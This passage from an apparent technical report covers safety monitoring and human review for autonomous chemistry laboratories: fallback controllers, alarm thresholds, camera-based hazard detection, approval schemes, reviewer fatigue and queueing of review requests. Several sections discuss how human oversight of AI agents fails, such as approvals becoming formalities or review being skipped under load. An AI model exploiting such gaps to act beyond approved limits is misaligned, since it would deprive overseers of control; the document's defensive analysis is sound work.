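Pick and place improved the most, with a safety failure rate of 1.7 percent at the 95th percentile, compared with 11.3 percent for a single network without a fallback. In vial insertion, the fallback raised both the success rate and the rate of safety failures. The remaining runs timed out, and their share fell from about 27 percent to 7 percent at the 90th percentile. The fallback seems to have completed some insertions that would otherwise have stalled, but dropped or tipped the vial in others.

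Per 100 attempts, that is about 8 more successes and 12 more safety failures. If a timeout does no harm, the switch is worthwhile only when the harm from a dropped vial is less than about 70 percent of the value of a successful insertion. This might be true for salt water, but not for a toxic solution. If the robot is still holding a vial of toxic solution, a better fallback might be to keep it upright and wait.

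Adding networks did not always help either. Without a fallback, insertion succeeded in 21.3 percent of runs with one network, 55.0 percent with ten and 42.0 percent with 15. Jones and colleagues suspect that the largest ensemble made the movements too cautious, so runs timed out.

Some failures went undetected because the networks can predict the same wrong movement, which keeps the variance below the threshold. A vial could then end up slightly misplaced in the rack. In other cases the system switched to the fallback too late, and a vial released at an angle toppled out of the rack, which supports only the vial's lower half. Jones and colleagues propose adding force sensors. The fallback itself also sometimes tipped the object when it took over at a bad moment. A laboratory should therefore test a fallback from the positions in which it will take over, including halfway through a grasp.

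All these rates come from simulation. The team also ran pick and place on a real Franka robot arm without retraining the networks. The networks ran inside the simulator and sent joint positions to the arm. The paper describes the transfer as successful but reports no success rate, and the demonstration did not include insertion, the task in which the fallback increased safety failures.

### Choosing the alarm window

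SAFE-CHEM's requirement of eight high readings came from a test on recorded runs. The test compared settings by F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. Requiring one high reading scored 0.67 on all three tasks, the same as an alarm that sounds in every run would score if half the runs failed. Requiring eight scored between 0.87 and 0.91, and requiring ten scored slightly lower.

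A simpler example shows the trade-off. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second. In normal operation, 1 percent of readings exceed the limit by chance, and during a real fault, half of them do.

| Alarm rule | False alarms | Average time to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Any single high reading | 36 an hour | 2 seconds |
| Three in a row | One every 12 days | 14 seconds |
| Any three of the last ten | One every 8 hours | 6 seconds |

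Requiring more high readings reduces false alarms but delays the response. If the required number stays the same, a longer window detects an intermittent fault sooner but raises more false alarms. Jones and colleagues also found more false alarms with longer windows, and more missed failures with shorter ones. They report that longer windows delayed detection as well. Their formula would produce that delay only if the required number also rose, because a longer window contains every reading that a shorter one does.

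The false-alarm figures in the table assume that errors are independent. Real errors often come in bursts, for example when a bubble sticks to a temperature probe for ten seconds. To avoid being triggered by such a burst, an alarm has to wait longer than the burst lasts, which may be too long for a fast process. In that case, adding a second sensor of a different kind is more useful than lengthening the wait.

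### What cameras add

Cameras can show things that a probe in the flask cannot, such as a spill on the floor or a person lying next to a robot. Chemist Eye (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a monitoring system at the University of Liverpool, watches for people without lab coats, people who may have collapsed, and hot spots that could become fires. It uses vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to interpret the scene and choose where mobile robots should go.

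The paper reports success rates of 88 percent for spotting hazards and 95 percent for decisions. Both figures come from replayed recordings and simulated events, because staging real fires and emergencies near robots would have been unsafe. The recognition tests covered lab coats and posture, not chemical hazards. The 95 percent rate also depended on giving the model a list of positions already filtered for safety. Without it, the two models that ran locally chose acceptable positions in only three to six of ten fire trials, and sometimes sent a robot close to the fire. Each setting with the list had only ten trials, and 19 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as 75 percent.

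The local vision-language models were also slow, usually needing 3 to 10 seconds to interpret a scene. An infrared camera with a fixed alarm temperature, 55 °C in the tests, reported a hot spot in about 0.3 seconds. The models are fast enough to call for help after a collapse, but a solvent fire can spread within seconds. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that the models they tested are "not yet trustworthy for making autonomous safety-related decisions" and recommend using them to alert people. They tested small or older models, so newer ones may do better.

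Another Liverpool system has stronger evidence from hardware. *PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave a mobile robot cameras and a gas sensor. If a quick check found something unusual, the robot stopped and a second model classified the problem. The robot then either continued or sent a picture to a chemist and waited. In 60 runs, half of them with staged hazards such as spills and broken glass, the system missed no hazards and raised no false alarms. With only 30 hazards tested, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 10 percent. The checks lengthened hazard-free tasks by 8 to 57 percent.

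The combination of sensors mattered because each type had weaknesses. When the team tested the gas sensor alone, the robot failed to stop promptly in three cases, and readings from spilled isopropanol were often below the alarm limit. The cameras had trouble with small transparent objects.

Models that detect robot failures can lose accuracy in new settings. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LabRobFail*, trained a model on simulated robot failures. It correctly classified runs as failed or successful in 90.8 percent of cases in familiar settings, but in only 71.0 percent when both the scene and the objects were new. When used to supervise simulated runs live, it raised success rates by 4 to 16 percentage points. The largest gain was in pouring, which still succeeded in only 12 of 25 attempts.

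General models have trouble picking out the relevant details in a picture. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, tested seven models on 1,207 synthetic laboratory images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.62 from the images alone and 0.94 from written descriptions of the objects and their positions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.86 and 0.96. A laboratory could therefore help a model by giving it records of what is in each vessel. But a single image cannot show that a reaction is speeding up, so the laboratory still needs a temperature probe.

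### Restarting

A stopped run can become dangerous again when it resumes, for example if the software restarts a pump while unreacted reagent is still in the flask. The record of the stop should therefore include what was in each vessel and how long it had been there.

The flow-chemistry platform of Möller and colleagues has two useful rules. First, if the same fault occurs twice in a row, a person has to intervene, even if the software classes the fault as minor. The software matches faults by error type and device rather than by the wording of the message, because the volumes and times in the messages vary. Second, if the control program crashes during a campaign, it puts the robot in an error state when it restarts instead of continuing from the last recorded step, because the record may no longer match what is on the bench.

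## Handing a decision to a human reviewer

Someone has to decide whether a run may resume after a stop, and some runs may also need a person's approval before they start. A laboratory needs to settle in advance which decisions go to a person, who that person is, and what the machines do if nobody answers.

### Approval, limits and advice

People can approve every action, in which case the software does nothing until someone agrees. They can also approve the limits of a campaign once, after which the software works freely within those limits and sends exceptions to a person. In the loosest arrangement, the software makes recommendations, and the work continues whether or not people follow them.

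Having a person approve every action becomes impractical when there are many actions. AutoDNA's week-long run took a hardware step about every 63 seconds. At 30 seconds per approval, a reviewer would have needed 78 hours to approve them all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approving every action impossible for an agent that plans and acts over a long task. It is more realistic for short tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68 percent of which run at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

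A laboratory can make approval workable by asking the reviewer to approve a whole run instead of each pipette movement. The reviewer separately approves the few irreversible steps, such as starting a feed or moving a reaction to a bigger flask.

| Arrangement | If nobody answers | Main weakness | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every run | The run does not start | Approval can become a habit | Tier C |
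| A person approves limits and decides exceptions | Work continues inside the limits, and exceptions wait | The software may not recognise an exception | Tier B |
| A person receives advice | Work continues | People may miss or ignore a warning | Tier A |

In tier C, where the worst result is an injury, a fire or a toxic release, the system should leave the reagents unmixed if the reviewer does not respond. An approved run must still stay within the hard limits, and the reviewer cannot waive a limit for a single run.

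In tier B, a reviewer might permit 40 runs using three solvents at temperatures from 20 to 60 °C. Exceptions that send a run back to the reviewer could include a substituted reagent, a pressure outside the predicted range, or the same fault twice in a row. No one will review a damaging run that stays within the limits and triggers none of these exceptions, so the limits themselves have to be safe.

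In tier A, ignoring a warning usually means losing only a sample. Irreplaceable samples and results that are about to be published, such as A-Lab's list of new compounds, need more protection.

*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) proposes a similar division for biology. Scientists would set goals and constraints, instruments would report evidence that software can check, and people would make the high-consequence decisions.

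### The US rule on prior approval

American laboratories that use hazardous chemicals already have to decide which work needs permission. Section 1910.1450 of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires a written Chemical Hygiene Plan that states when an operation, procedure or activity "shall require prior approval from the employer or the employer's designee".

Under the rule, the employer chooses which operations need approval. An autonomous laboratory could list every tier C run, any increase in quantity that changes the tier, and any change to a hard limit. The standard does not define "designee", so the plan should name the people who may approve each kind of work. The employer must review the plan at least once a year, but a laboratory that tries new chemistry every day will probably need to update the list more often.

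A plan can meet this rule and still leave out some of the worst hazards. The standard defines a hazardous chemical mainly by health dangers such as toxicity or cancer. OSHA's page on the standard, *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories*, defines explosives, flammable substances and oxidisers separately, as physical hazards. Texas Tech's plan had this gap. The approval list should therefore start from the consequence tiers rather than the legal definition.

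### One approval for 28 wells

The Toronto dye campaign tested approved limits on a real instrument. When the agent asked to start, a panel showed the researcher the proposed limits, with buttons to approve or deny them. After the researcher approved, the agent could choose and submit measurements from the 28-well plate without asking again. This let it submit 13 wells during the 8 hours 27 minutes when the researcher sent no messages.

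Software checked each request before it reached the instrument. Liu and colleagues logged 465 tool calls by the agent, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason for the refusal | Requests |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent had repeated an identical request | 3 |
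| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

Only the first of these refusals led to a human decision. The agent posted its request in the project's chat room, and the researcher then enabled it. In the other 11 cases, the agent read the error message and adjusted. The refusals are good evidence that the software could keep order in a queue, but none involved chemical danger.

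About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30 outside the approval process. The campaign used exactly 20, so the change did no harm. But if a temperature limit could be changed the same way, a reaction could run under conditions that nobody had approved. An amendment should go through the same panel as the original approval and show the old and new values side by side.

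The injection limit can also change how the agent searches. Liu and colleagues later replayed the measurements with different limits. The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, but when it had enough injections for the whole plate, it went through the wells in order and reached the best one at its 21st. The team ran only one replay with that limit, so the result could be due to chance. Still, someone who approves a generous limit to be safe may get a slower search.

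Liu and colleagues state that their campaign did not test a procedure in which a predefined condition pauses the work and triggers human review, and the reviewer decides whether to resume or abort. They also describe their checks as operational rather than chemical.

Nobody used the emergency stop either. It blocks new requests and the rest of the campaign until a person releases the stop, but an injection already under way runs to the end. Letting it finish is reasonable for a measurement, but in a synthesis the stop would also have to put the reaction in a safe state.

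### Advice at Polybot

Polybot, a robotic laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, used the advisory arrangement in a study of polymers that conduct both electrons and ions, which could be useful in wearable electronics. Polybot deposited each polymer, built transistors from it and measured them, while its algorithms chose the next processing conditions. A separate algorithm, the adviser, tracked their progress and showed trends to the scientists on a live stream.

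Argonne National Laboratory's *"AI adviser" accelerates robotic design of advanced electronic materials* describes two occasions when scientists acted on the AI adviser's findings. As improvements got smaller, the adviser suggested a different algorithm for choosing experiments. The scientists switched, and performance rose significantly. The adviser also found that deposition speed contributed most to the improvement, so the scientists widened the range of speeds. The study took 64 experiments, out of more than 4,300 possible combinations of conditions.

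The team published the work in Nature Chemical Engineering in December 2025. According to Dailing, in *"AI advisor" helps self-driving labs share control*, the new polymers performed 150 percent better than those from the previous leading technique. That comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the adviser, the scientists' judgement or the new algorithm.

Henry Chan, one of the study's leaders, told Dailing that the interaction is still mostly one-way: the adviser supplies information and people "take optional actions". This works well for a search strategy, because a missed message only makes the search less efficient. If the message were about an overheating flask, the pump would keep running until somebody read it.

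### Who should review what

A reviewer without the right knowledge can make a protocol worse. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) tested this with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's protocol-writing system. They wrote correct procedures for five experiments, from simple calibration samples to timed syntheses on several plates, and compared them with the protocols the system produced under three levels of human help.

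| Help | Who gave it | Instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | An automatic reply, in ten runs per experiment | Tell the system to use its best judgement | The baseline |
| Non-expert | Three data scientists or software engineers | Answer questions, but do not volunteer corrections | Less accurate than no help on simple to moderately difficult experiments |
| Expert | One systems engineer who knew the robot well | Answer questions and correct errors | More accurate on most experiments |

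The non-experts' answers were sometimes unclear, and the system did better when it decided on its own. But the comparison with the expert exaggerates the value of expertise, because only the expert was allowed to correct mistakes. The comparison also included only one expert and three non-experts, too few to show how much people differ within each group.

Even the expert missed errors in three of the five experiments. AutoLabs left out the stirring commands in one, assigned caps and stirring to the wrong plates in another, and set a stirring rate of zero in a third. Such errors can affect safety. The experiment with the misplaced caps heats mixtures containing methanol and ethanol to 80 °C, and an open vial would give off flammable vapour.

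Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that experts guide the overall strategy while automated checks cover the details. But their fully automatic runs often lacked important settings, which they attribute partly to missing information about the robot, such as its range of shaking speeds. A language model that reviews the output may repeat the mistake if its instructions omit the same information. A few lines of ordinary code can check that every heated vial has a cap and a stirring rate, leaving the expert to judge the chemistry. The tests used GPT-4o and o3-mini, so current models would probably make fewer errors.

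The hazard should determine who receives a request:

- Heat or pressure: someone who can interpret calorimetry data and knows the reactor.
- Toxic gas: someone who understands exposure limits and ventilation.
- A possible collision: the engineer who maintains the robot.
- A doubtful result: a specialist in the measurement.

In Toronto, three organic chemists independently checked the agent's identification of the dye. A run with several serious hazards may need more than one reviewer, each approving only the part they understand.

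The US standard requires a Chemical Hygiene Officer with suitable training or experience, but that person's job is to give technical guidance on the chemical hygiene plan. An expert in solvent exposure may know little about runaway reactions. If nobody available can judge a hazard, the laboratory should refuse the run or take a measurement, because an unqualified reviewer's guess makes the run look safer without reducing the risk.

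### Writing a review request

If a request contains only "low confidence, approve?", the reviewer must either reconstruct the problem or trust the software. The table shows a more complete request for the example reaction, in which a pump slowly adds one reagent to a litre of mixture. The earlier experiments are invented.

| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Add the reagent over 100 minutes at 25 °C, at an overall strength of 2 mol/L |
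| Worst credible outcome | The cooling fails, the pump keeps running, and the solvent boils and catches fire (tier C) |
| Reason for the flag | Every tier C run needs approval, and this one is five times as concentrated as any before it |
| Nearest known experiments | Four runs at 0.4 mol/L in 50 millilitres, all without incident; none in a litre |
| Options | Approve; use 0.4 mol/L instead; measure the heat of reaction first; refuse |
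| Deadline | Friday at 16:00, when the reagent solution expires |
| If no one answers | The reagents stay in separate, closed bottles, and the request lapses |

A request for human review should give the worst outcome before the reason for the flag, because a small statistical anomaly can accompany a serious danger. It should list the most similar past experiments, including failures, and explain how they differ from the proposed one. For example, four uneventful runs in a small flask are weak evidence that a one-litre batch will be safe, because the larger batch loses heat much more slowly. The request should also link to the original measurements so that the reviewer does not depend on the model's summary.

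The options should include a safer version that the reviewer can choose with one click, so that they don't have to pick between a dangerous experiment and none. At 0.4 mol/L, the reaction would warm the mixture by only 33 K even if all the reagent reacted at once and no heat escaped. The mixture would reach 58 °C, which is below the solvent's boiling point of 66 °C.

The deadline in this example is set for convenience, but during a run the request must include how long the safe state will last. If the reviewer will be away for longer than that, the laboratory needs a deputy reviewer or must hold the reaction at a lower temperature. If the deadline passes without a reply, the software must never treat the silence as consent.

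### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable view of AI.

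The problem is older than language models and affects trained professionals too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research from 1999 in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. It also cites work from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI system's wrong answer.

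Refusing a run should therefore take no more effort than approving it. If a refusal requires a written justification and an approval takes one click, the form biases the reviewer toward approval. A laboratory could also ask the reviewer to name the worst hazard before seeing the model's estimate. This takes longer, so it makes most sense in tier C.

Reviewers can also check carefully and still miss the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that gave no visible sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. In a laboratory, confirming that a protocol loads and its volumes add up is a generic check, which will pass even if the robot is about to use the wrong bottle. Scanning the bottle's label can reveal that mistake. Each request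 for a tier C run should suggest at least one check that, like the scan, targets a particular fault.

A clearer display may not improve a reviewer's decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With a long display of the agent's steps, people missed small errors that had large effects. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The review request above might also make reviewers faster and more confident without making them more accurate, so a laboratory should test whether it improves decisions before relying on it.

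*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the work while it happens. In a slow addition, for example, the reviewer could approve only the first tenth of the reagent, which could warm the mixture to 42 °C at most, even without cooling. After adding this portion, the software would stop the pump and send the reviewer the measured and predicted heat release. If the two differed, most of the reagent would not yet have been added.

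Most of this evidence comes from outside chemistry. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that oversight research consists largely of conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The AutoLabs comparison is closer to a real laboratory, but it measured whether protocols were correct, not whether reviewers recognised a dangerous reaction. The 20 percent miss rate in the threshold examples is therefore an assumption that each laboratory has to replace with its own figure.

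### Reviewers who change during the day

A reviewer's error rate can also change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74 percent in the early morning to 71.70 percent in the late morning.

A similar decline in a laboratory would make the reviewer reject about 11 more of every 100 good runs. If each rejected good run wastes $100, this adds $11 to the average cost of reviewing a good run. The figure covers only false alarms, so it doesn't show whether tired reviewers also miss more dangerous runs.

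Reviewers who pass an entrance test can still become less accurate during a session. In a set of image labels collected online, Mou and colleagues found nine people who had passed the official attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

Their proposed remedy is a program that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and uses this record to assign the next case to the expert or a model. They tested it on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time. It consistently outperformed a standard method that did not account for these changes. However, the program gives the case to the model when the expert is doing badly. In tier C, a laboratory should instead send the request to another qualified person or hold the run until the first reviewer has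 rested.

The program also needs feedback on whether the reviewer was right, but a laboratory rarely finds out, because most dangerous runs end without an accident even if the reviewer wrongly approves them. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need direct evaluation.

A lab can estimate how often a reviewer misses dangerous proposals by mixing proposals with known answers into the reviewer's normal work. Some of these have to be safe, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The estimate will be rough at first. If a reviewer misses 4 of 20 dangerous proposals, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 6 to 44 percent. The software must also block the planted dangerous proposals even if the reviewer approves them.

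## Balancing throughput against the reviewers' time

Requests pile up if they arrive faster than people can review them. Suppose the software in an autonomous laboratory proposes 200 experiments a day and a review takes ten minutes on average. If one reviewer is always on duty, the laboratory can review 144 proposals a day, or 72 percent of them. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least four people working in shifts.

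Waits get long well before the flagged share reaches 72 percent, because proposals arrive at irregular intervals. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula for waiting times to people who check the output of AI systems. Adding the review itself gives the mean time from flag to decision:

T = s + s · ρ/(1 − ρ) · (1 + c²)/2

Here s is the average review time, ρ is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews, and c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. The mean times in the table assume random arrivals and random review times with c² = 1, which reduces the formula to s/(1 − ρ).

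| Share flagged | Reviews needed a day | Mean time to a decision, reviewer always on duty | With one eight-hour shift a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 14 minutes | About 27 cases waiting each morning |
| 50% | 100 | 33 minutes | Backlog grows by 52 cases a day |
| 70% | 140 | 6 hours | Backlog grows by 92 cases a day |
| Above 72% | More than 144 | Queue grows without end | Backlog grows by more than 96 cases a day |

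A single eight-hour shift allows 48 reviews, or 24 percent of the proposals. If the laboratory flags 20 percent, about 27 cases arrive during the 16 hours when nobody is there, and the reviewer needs about six hours to catch up. A flagged run then waits about seven hours on average instead of 14 minutes. If nobody works at weekends either, capacity falls to 17 percent of the week's proposals, so flagging 20 percent is too much.

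Mistakes that reviewers miss can make the queue much longer, because the same reviewers often have to spend a long time fixing them. Suppose the laboratory flags half its proposals and one review in 100 leads to a five-hour clean-up by the reviewer. The average work per case rises only from 10 to 13 minutes, but the mean time to a decision rises from 33 minutes to about seven hours. Having someone else do the clean-up would help.

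Only proposals whose reagents are still unmixed belong in this queue, because a live run that goes wrong needs its automatic response first.

### When one flag in 56 is real

When dangerous runs are rare, even a good monitor raises mostly false flags. Suppose one run in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 90 percent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. In 1,000 runs it raises about 50 false flags and 0.9 real ones, so about one flag in 56 is real.

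At 200 proposals a day, the reviewer sees about ten flags a day and a real hazard every five or six days. Finding each one takes more than nine hours of reviewing. The monitor also fails to flag a dangerous run about once every 50 days.

Improving the monitor's catch rate from 90 to 99 percent would prevent most of its misses, but it would hardly change the share of flags reaching the reviewer that are real, which would be one in 51. Cutting false alarms from 5 to 1 percent instead would raise that share to one in 12.

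A reviewer who approved all the flagged runs without reading them would be right 98 percent of the time. When nearly all alarms turn out not to matter, people stop responding to them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The queue gives reviewers another reason to skim. If the laboratory flags 70 percent of its proposals, cutting the average review from ten minutes to eight reduces the time to a decision from six hours to 36 minutes. A manager who looked only at waiting times would see a great improvement and could miss that the reviews had become less careful.

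*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if human approval is only a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy allows. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a request, and checking a sample of reviews for quality. If review times in a laboratory fall and the reviewer rejects nothing for weeks, the work may have become safer, or the reviewer may have stopped reading the requests.

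### Alarm limits from process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades. On 24 July 1994, an explosion hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* reports that staff faced a barrage of alarms in the five hours before the explosion. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes how a lightning strike upset the process and set off an alarm every two to three seconds or faster. Several operators missed the liquid building up in a vessel, which then overfilled. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms.

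The main guidance today is EEMUA 191, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and the American standard ISA-18.2. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their limits for one operator's console:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, stable plant | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
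| Time in an alarm flood, which starts above ten alarms in ten minutes | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |

A target of one alarm every ten minutes, on average, allows 144 a day. Plants have often had far more. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) lists averages of 1,200 a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. However, Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, studied 37 operator consoles and concluded that plants could meet the target in normal operation, although not all did.

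For a laboratory, 144 alarms a day should be an upper limit rather than a goal. The guidance assumes that an operator takes about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover. One alarm every ten minutes would therefore fill the operator's whole day, and by the queue formula, alarms arriving at random times would pile up. Half that rate, 72 a day, is 36 percent of the proposals in the example and gives a mean time to a decision of 20 minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that its figures come from large plants with central control rooms and that smaller sites need to adjust them.

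A low alarm rate is not enough. The monitor in the rare-hazard example raises only ten flags a day, far below the limit, yet 55 out of 56 are false. HSE's principle that every alarm should be useful and have a defined response is a better guide. If reviewers would approve a certain kind of flag whatever the details, it only gets them into the habit of approving without checking.

The IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily, and checking how the past month or year would have looked without them. In a laboratory, most of the flags might come from one badly written rule, such as one that flags every reagent with no supplier on record. Filling in the records would remove those flags without making the monitor less sensitive to anything else.

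The guidance also recommends that about 80 percent of alarms have low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. When far more than 5 percent are high, either the plant is very unsafe or someone has set the priorities wrongly. A laboratory that starts every unfamiliar reaction in tier C will have too many high-priority alarms until it sets limits on heat and quantity that allow most reactions to move to a lower tier.

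### Letting the threshold rise with the queue

The cost formulas use a fixed price per review, $20 in the earlier example, to set the review threshold. But when the queue is long, each new case also delays the cases behind it. With a reviewer always on duty, one extra flag delays other cases by a total of about 5 minutes if the laboratory flags 20 percent of its proposals, and about 74 minutes if it flags 50 percent. At 70 percent, the total is about 210 hours, spread over many cases.

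Even if each hour of delay costs only ten cents, a 210-hour wait adds $21 to the cost of a review. In tier A, where the worst result is a lost sample, this raises the review threshold from 0.23 to 0.39. The refusal threshold falls to 0.41, so almost nothing in tier A is worth sending to a person. As the software flags fewer runs, the queue shortens and the review threshold falls again.

Research on learning to defer supports adjusting thresholds to the reviewers' workload. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) studied social-media platforms where software decides which posts people should check. They showed that fixed thresholds are inefficient because the number of posts and reviewers changes over time. Their algorithm sends a post to a person only if the expected loss from leaving it to the software exceeds the delay that review would cause. It estimates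 this delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, the algorithm did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, found a similar rule for a language model that can answer a question or pass it to an expert. The best policy defers fewer questions as the backlog grows. Their experiments assigned a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to a review, and 0.03 per round to each waiting case. With these penalties, the best policy never defers an answer that is more than about 69 percent likely to be right, even when the queue is empty. The queue held at most eight cases, and once it was full, every new answer was given without review.

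Such a policy can also stop learning, because the software gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If a few early results make one kind of answer look more reliable than it is, the software may stop deferring it and never get the reviews that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come back. Lykouris and Weng keep one place in the queue for a case whose review would improve the model's later decisions. A laboratory could likewise send a few unflagged tier A runs to a reviewer even on busy days.

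### Why the tier C threshold must stay fixed

Nothing in the formulas exempts dangerous work. Bartolucci and Vivo derive the review threshold as:

π* = θ/(κK)

θ is the cost of occupying the reviewer's time in a congested system, κ is how quickly reviewing reduces the risk of an undetected error, and K is the loss if an error gets through. A large K makes the threshold low, but if θ doubles, the threshold doubles too, whether K is the cost of a sample or of a fire. With the extra $21 from the example, the report's own tier C threshold would rise from about 1 in 133,000 to 1 in 78,000.

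A laboratory should not let runs skip review on busy days in tier C, where people could get hurt. No one can test whether a model's estimates are accurate at such low probabilities, so the laboratory would be choosing which runs to skip based on numbers that mean very little. Delaying a tier C run while its reagents are still in separate bottles can also lose at most the run's own value, $100 in the example, while an unreviewed accident could cost $5 million.

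Busy periods may also be the riskiest. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's calculations, the review threshold rose from 0.11 to 0.33 when high-risk drafts became more common and reviewers had more to do. Rational reviewers would therefore check less when more drafts needed checking. The same could happen when a laboratory starts a campaign with unfamiliar reagents, which produces more flags and more real hazards.

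When the tier C queue is full, the software should therefore hold or refuse new proposals, the opposite of Saketos and colleagues' policy. It can also stop the optimiser from proposing tier C runs until the queue shortens. In tier B, where equipment is at risk, the threshold can rise as the queue grows, but only up to a maximum that a person has set beforehand.

### Ways to save review time

There are other ways to shorten the queue, and each creates a risk of its own.

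| Method | What it saves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing similar runs together | Ten variants might take 20 minutes instead of 100 | One wrong decision applies to all ten |
| Approving a campaign once | One review covers every run within the limits | Nobody looks again for a hazard that the limits missed |
| Running safe work while flagged work waits | The machines stay busy | The optimiser learns mostly from unflagged conditions |
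| Ordering cases by consequence | Serious cases get a quick decision | Minor cases may wait until they expire |
| Using an automatic second check | Fewer flags reach a person | The check may clear a real hazard |

*Experiment-as-Code Labs* estimates that an agent can easily propose hundreds of variants an hour, and suggests batching those that share equipment settings. But two reactions that use the same oven program can have very different hazards, so a batch for review should contain runs with the same reagents and the same worst outcome. The reviewer should look hardest at the most concentrated run and the largest one.

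Campaign approval saves the most time, as the Toronto agent's unattended hours showed, but it needs a good way to handle exceptions. If the flow-chemistry platform of Möller and colleagues needs help with its samples during a run, it pauses and shows the technician the current layout. The same experiment resumes once the technician has corrected the layout, so the run isn't lost.

A review may barely reduce throughput if the machines do other work in the meantime. If they can carry out 150 runs a day and the software flags 20 percent of 200 proposals, the other 160 are enough to keep them busy for the day. Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that a synthesis can take hours and a stability test years, so the software may already have to propose several rounds before it gets any feedback. The held runs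 still matter because they are often the unfamiliar ones from which the optimiser would learn the most.

Ordering flagged cases by consequence helps most when the queue is long. Suppose the laboratory flags 70 percent of its proposals and the most serious tenth of the flagged cases go to the front. Their average wait for a decision falls from six hours to about 21 minutes, while the average for the rest rises only to 6.6 hours. Cases with deadlines still have to come first, because a reaction waiting in a temporary safe state is more urgent than a dangerous proposal that nobody has started.

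Some tasks require automatic checks. No person can inspect every well at scale, so *AEGIS* (2026), a system from Argonne National Laboratory for robots that dispense liquids, checks protocols before a run and watches for physical failures during it.

Letting such a check cancel flags is riskier than letting it add them. Suppose a second check clears 80 percent of the false flags in the rare-hazard example and wrongly clears 5 percent of the real ones. The reviewer sees about two flags a day instead of ten, and one in 13 is real. But a dangerous run gets past the monitors about every 34 days instead of every 50. Errors that the two checks share would make this worse. The trade may be worthwhile in tiers A and B, where the reviewer can use the time saved to look at the remaining flags properly. In tier C, a second check should only be able to add flags.

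Software can also store people's answers and reuse them. *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites ARCHITECT, a robot system that turns people's corrections into stored skills, which cut the number of questions from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial. Reusing an answer about one flask for a larger one could be dangerous, so each stored answer about a hazard should include the quantities and equipment it applies to.

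### The dispute over speed and oversight

Researchers disagree about how often an autonomous laboratory should stop for a person. Liu and colleagues, who ran the Toronto campaign, argue that a laboratory is autonomous only if its agent can be trusted to operate hardware unsupervised and can identify when to consult a person. In their view, people should handle exceptions and leave routine decisions between experiments to the agent. If a person had to approve every run, the laboratory could work only as fast as that person could approve runs.

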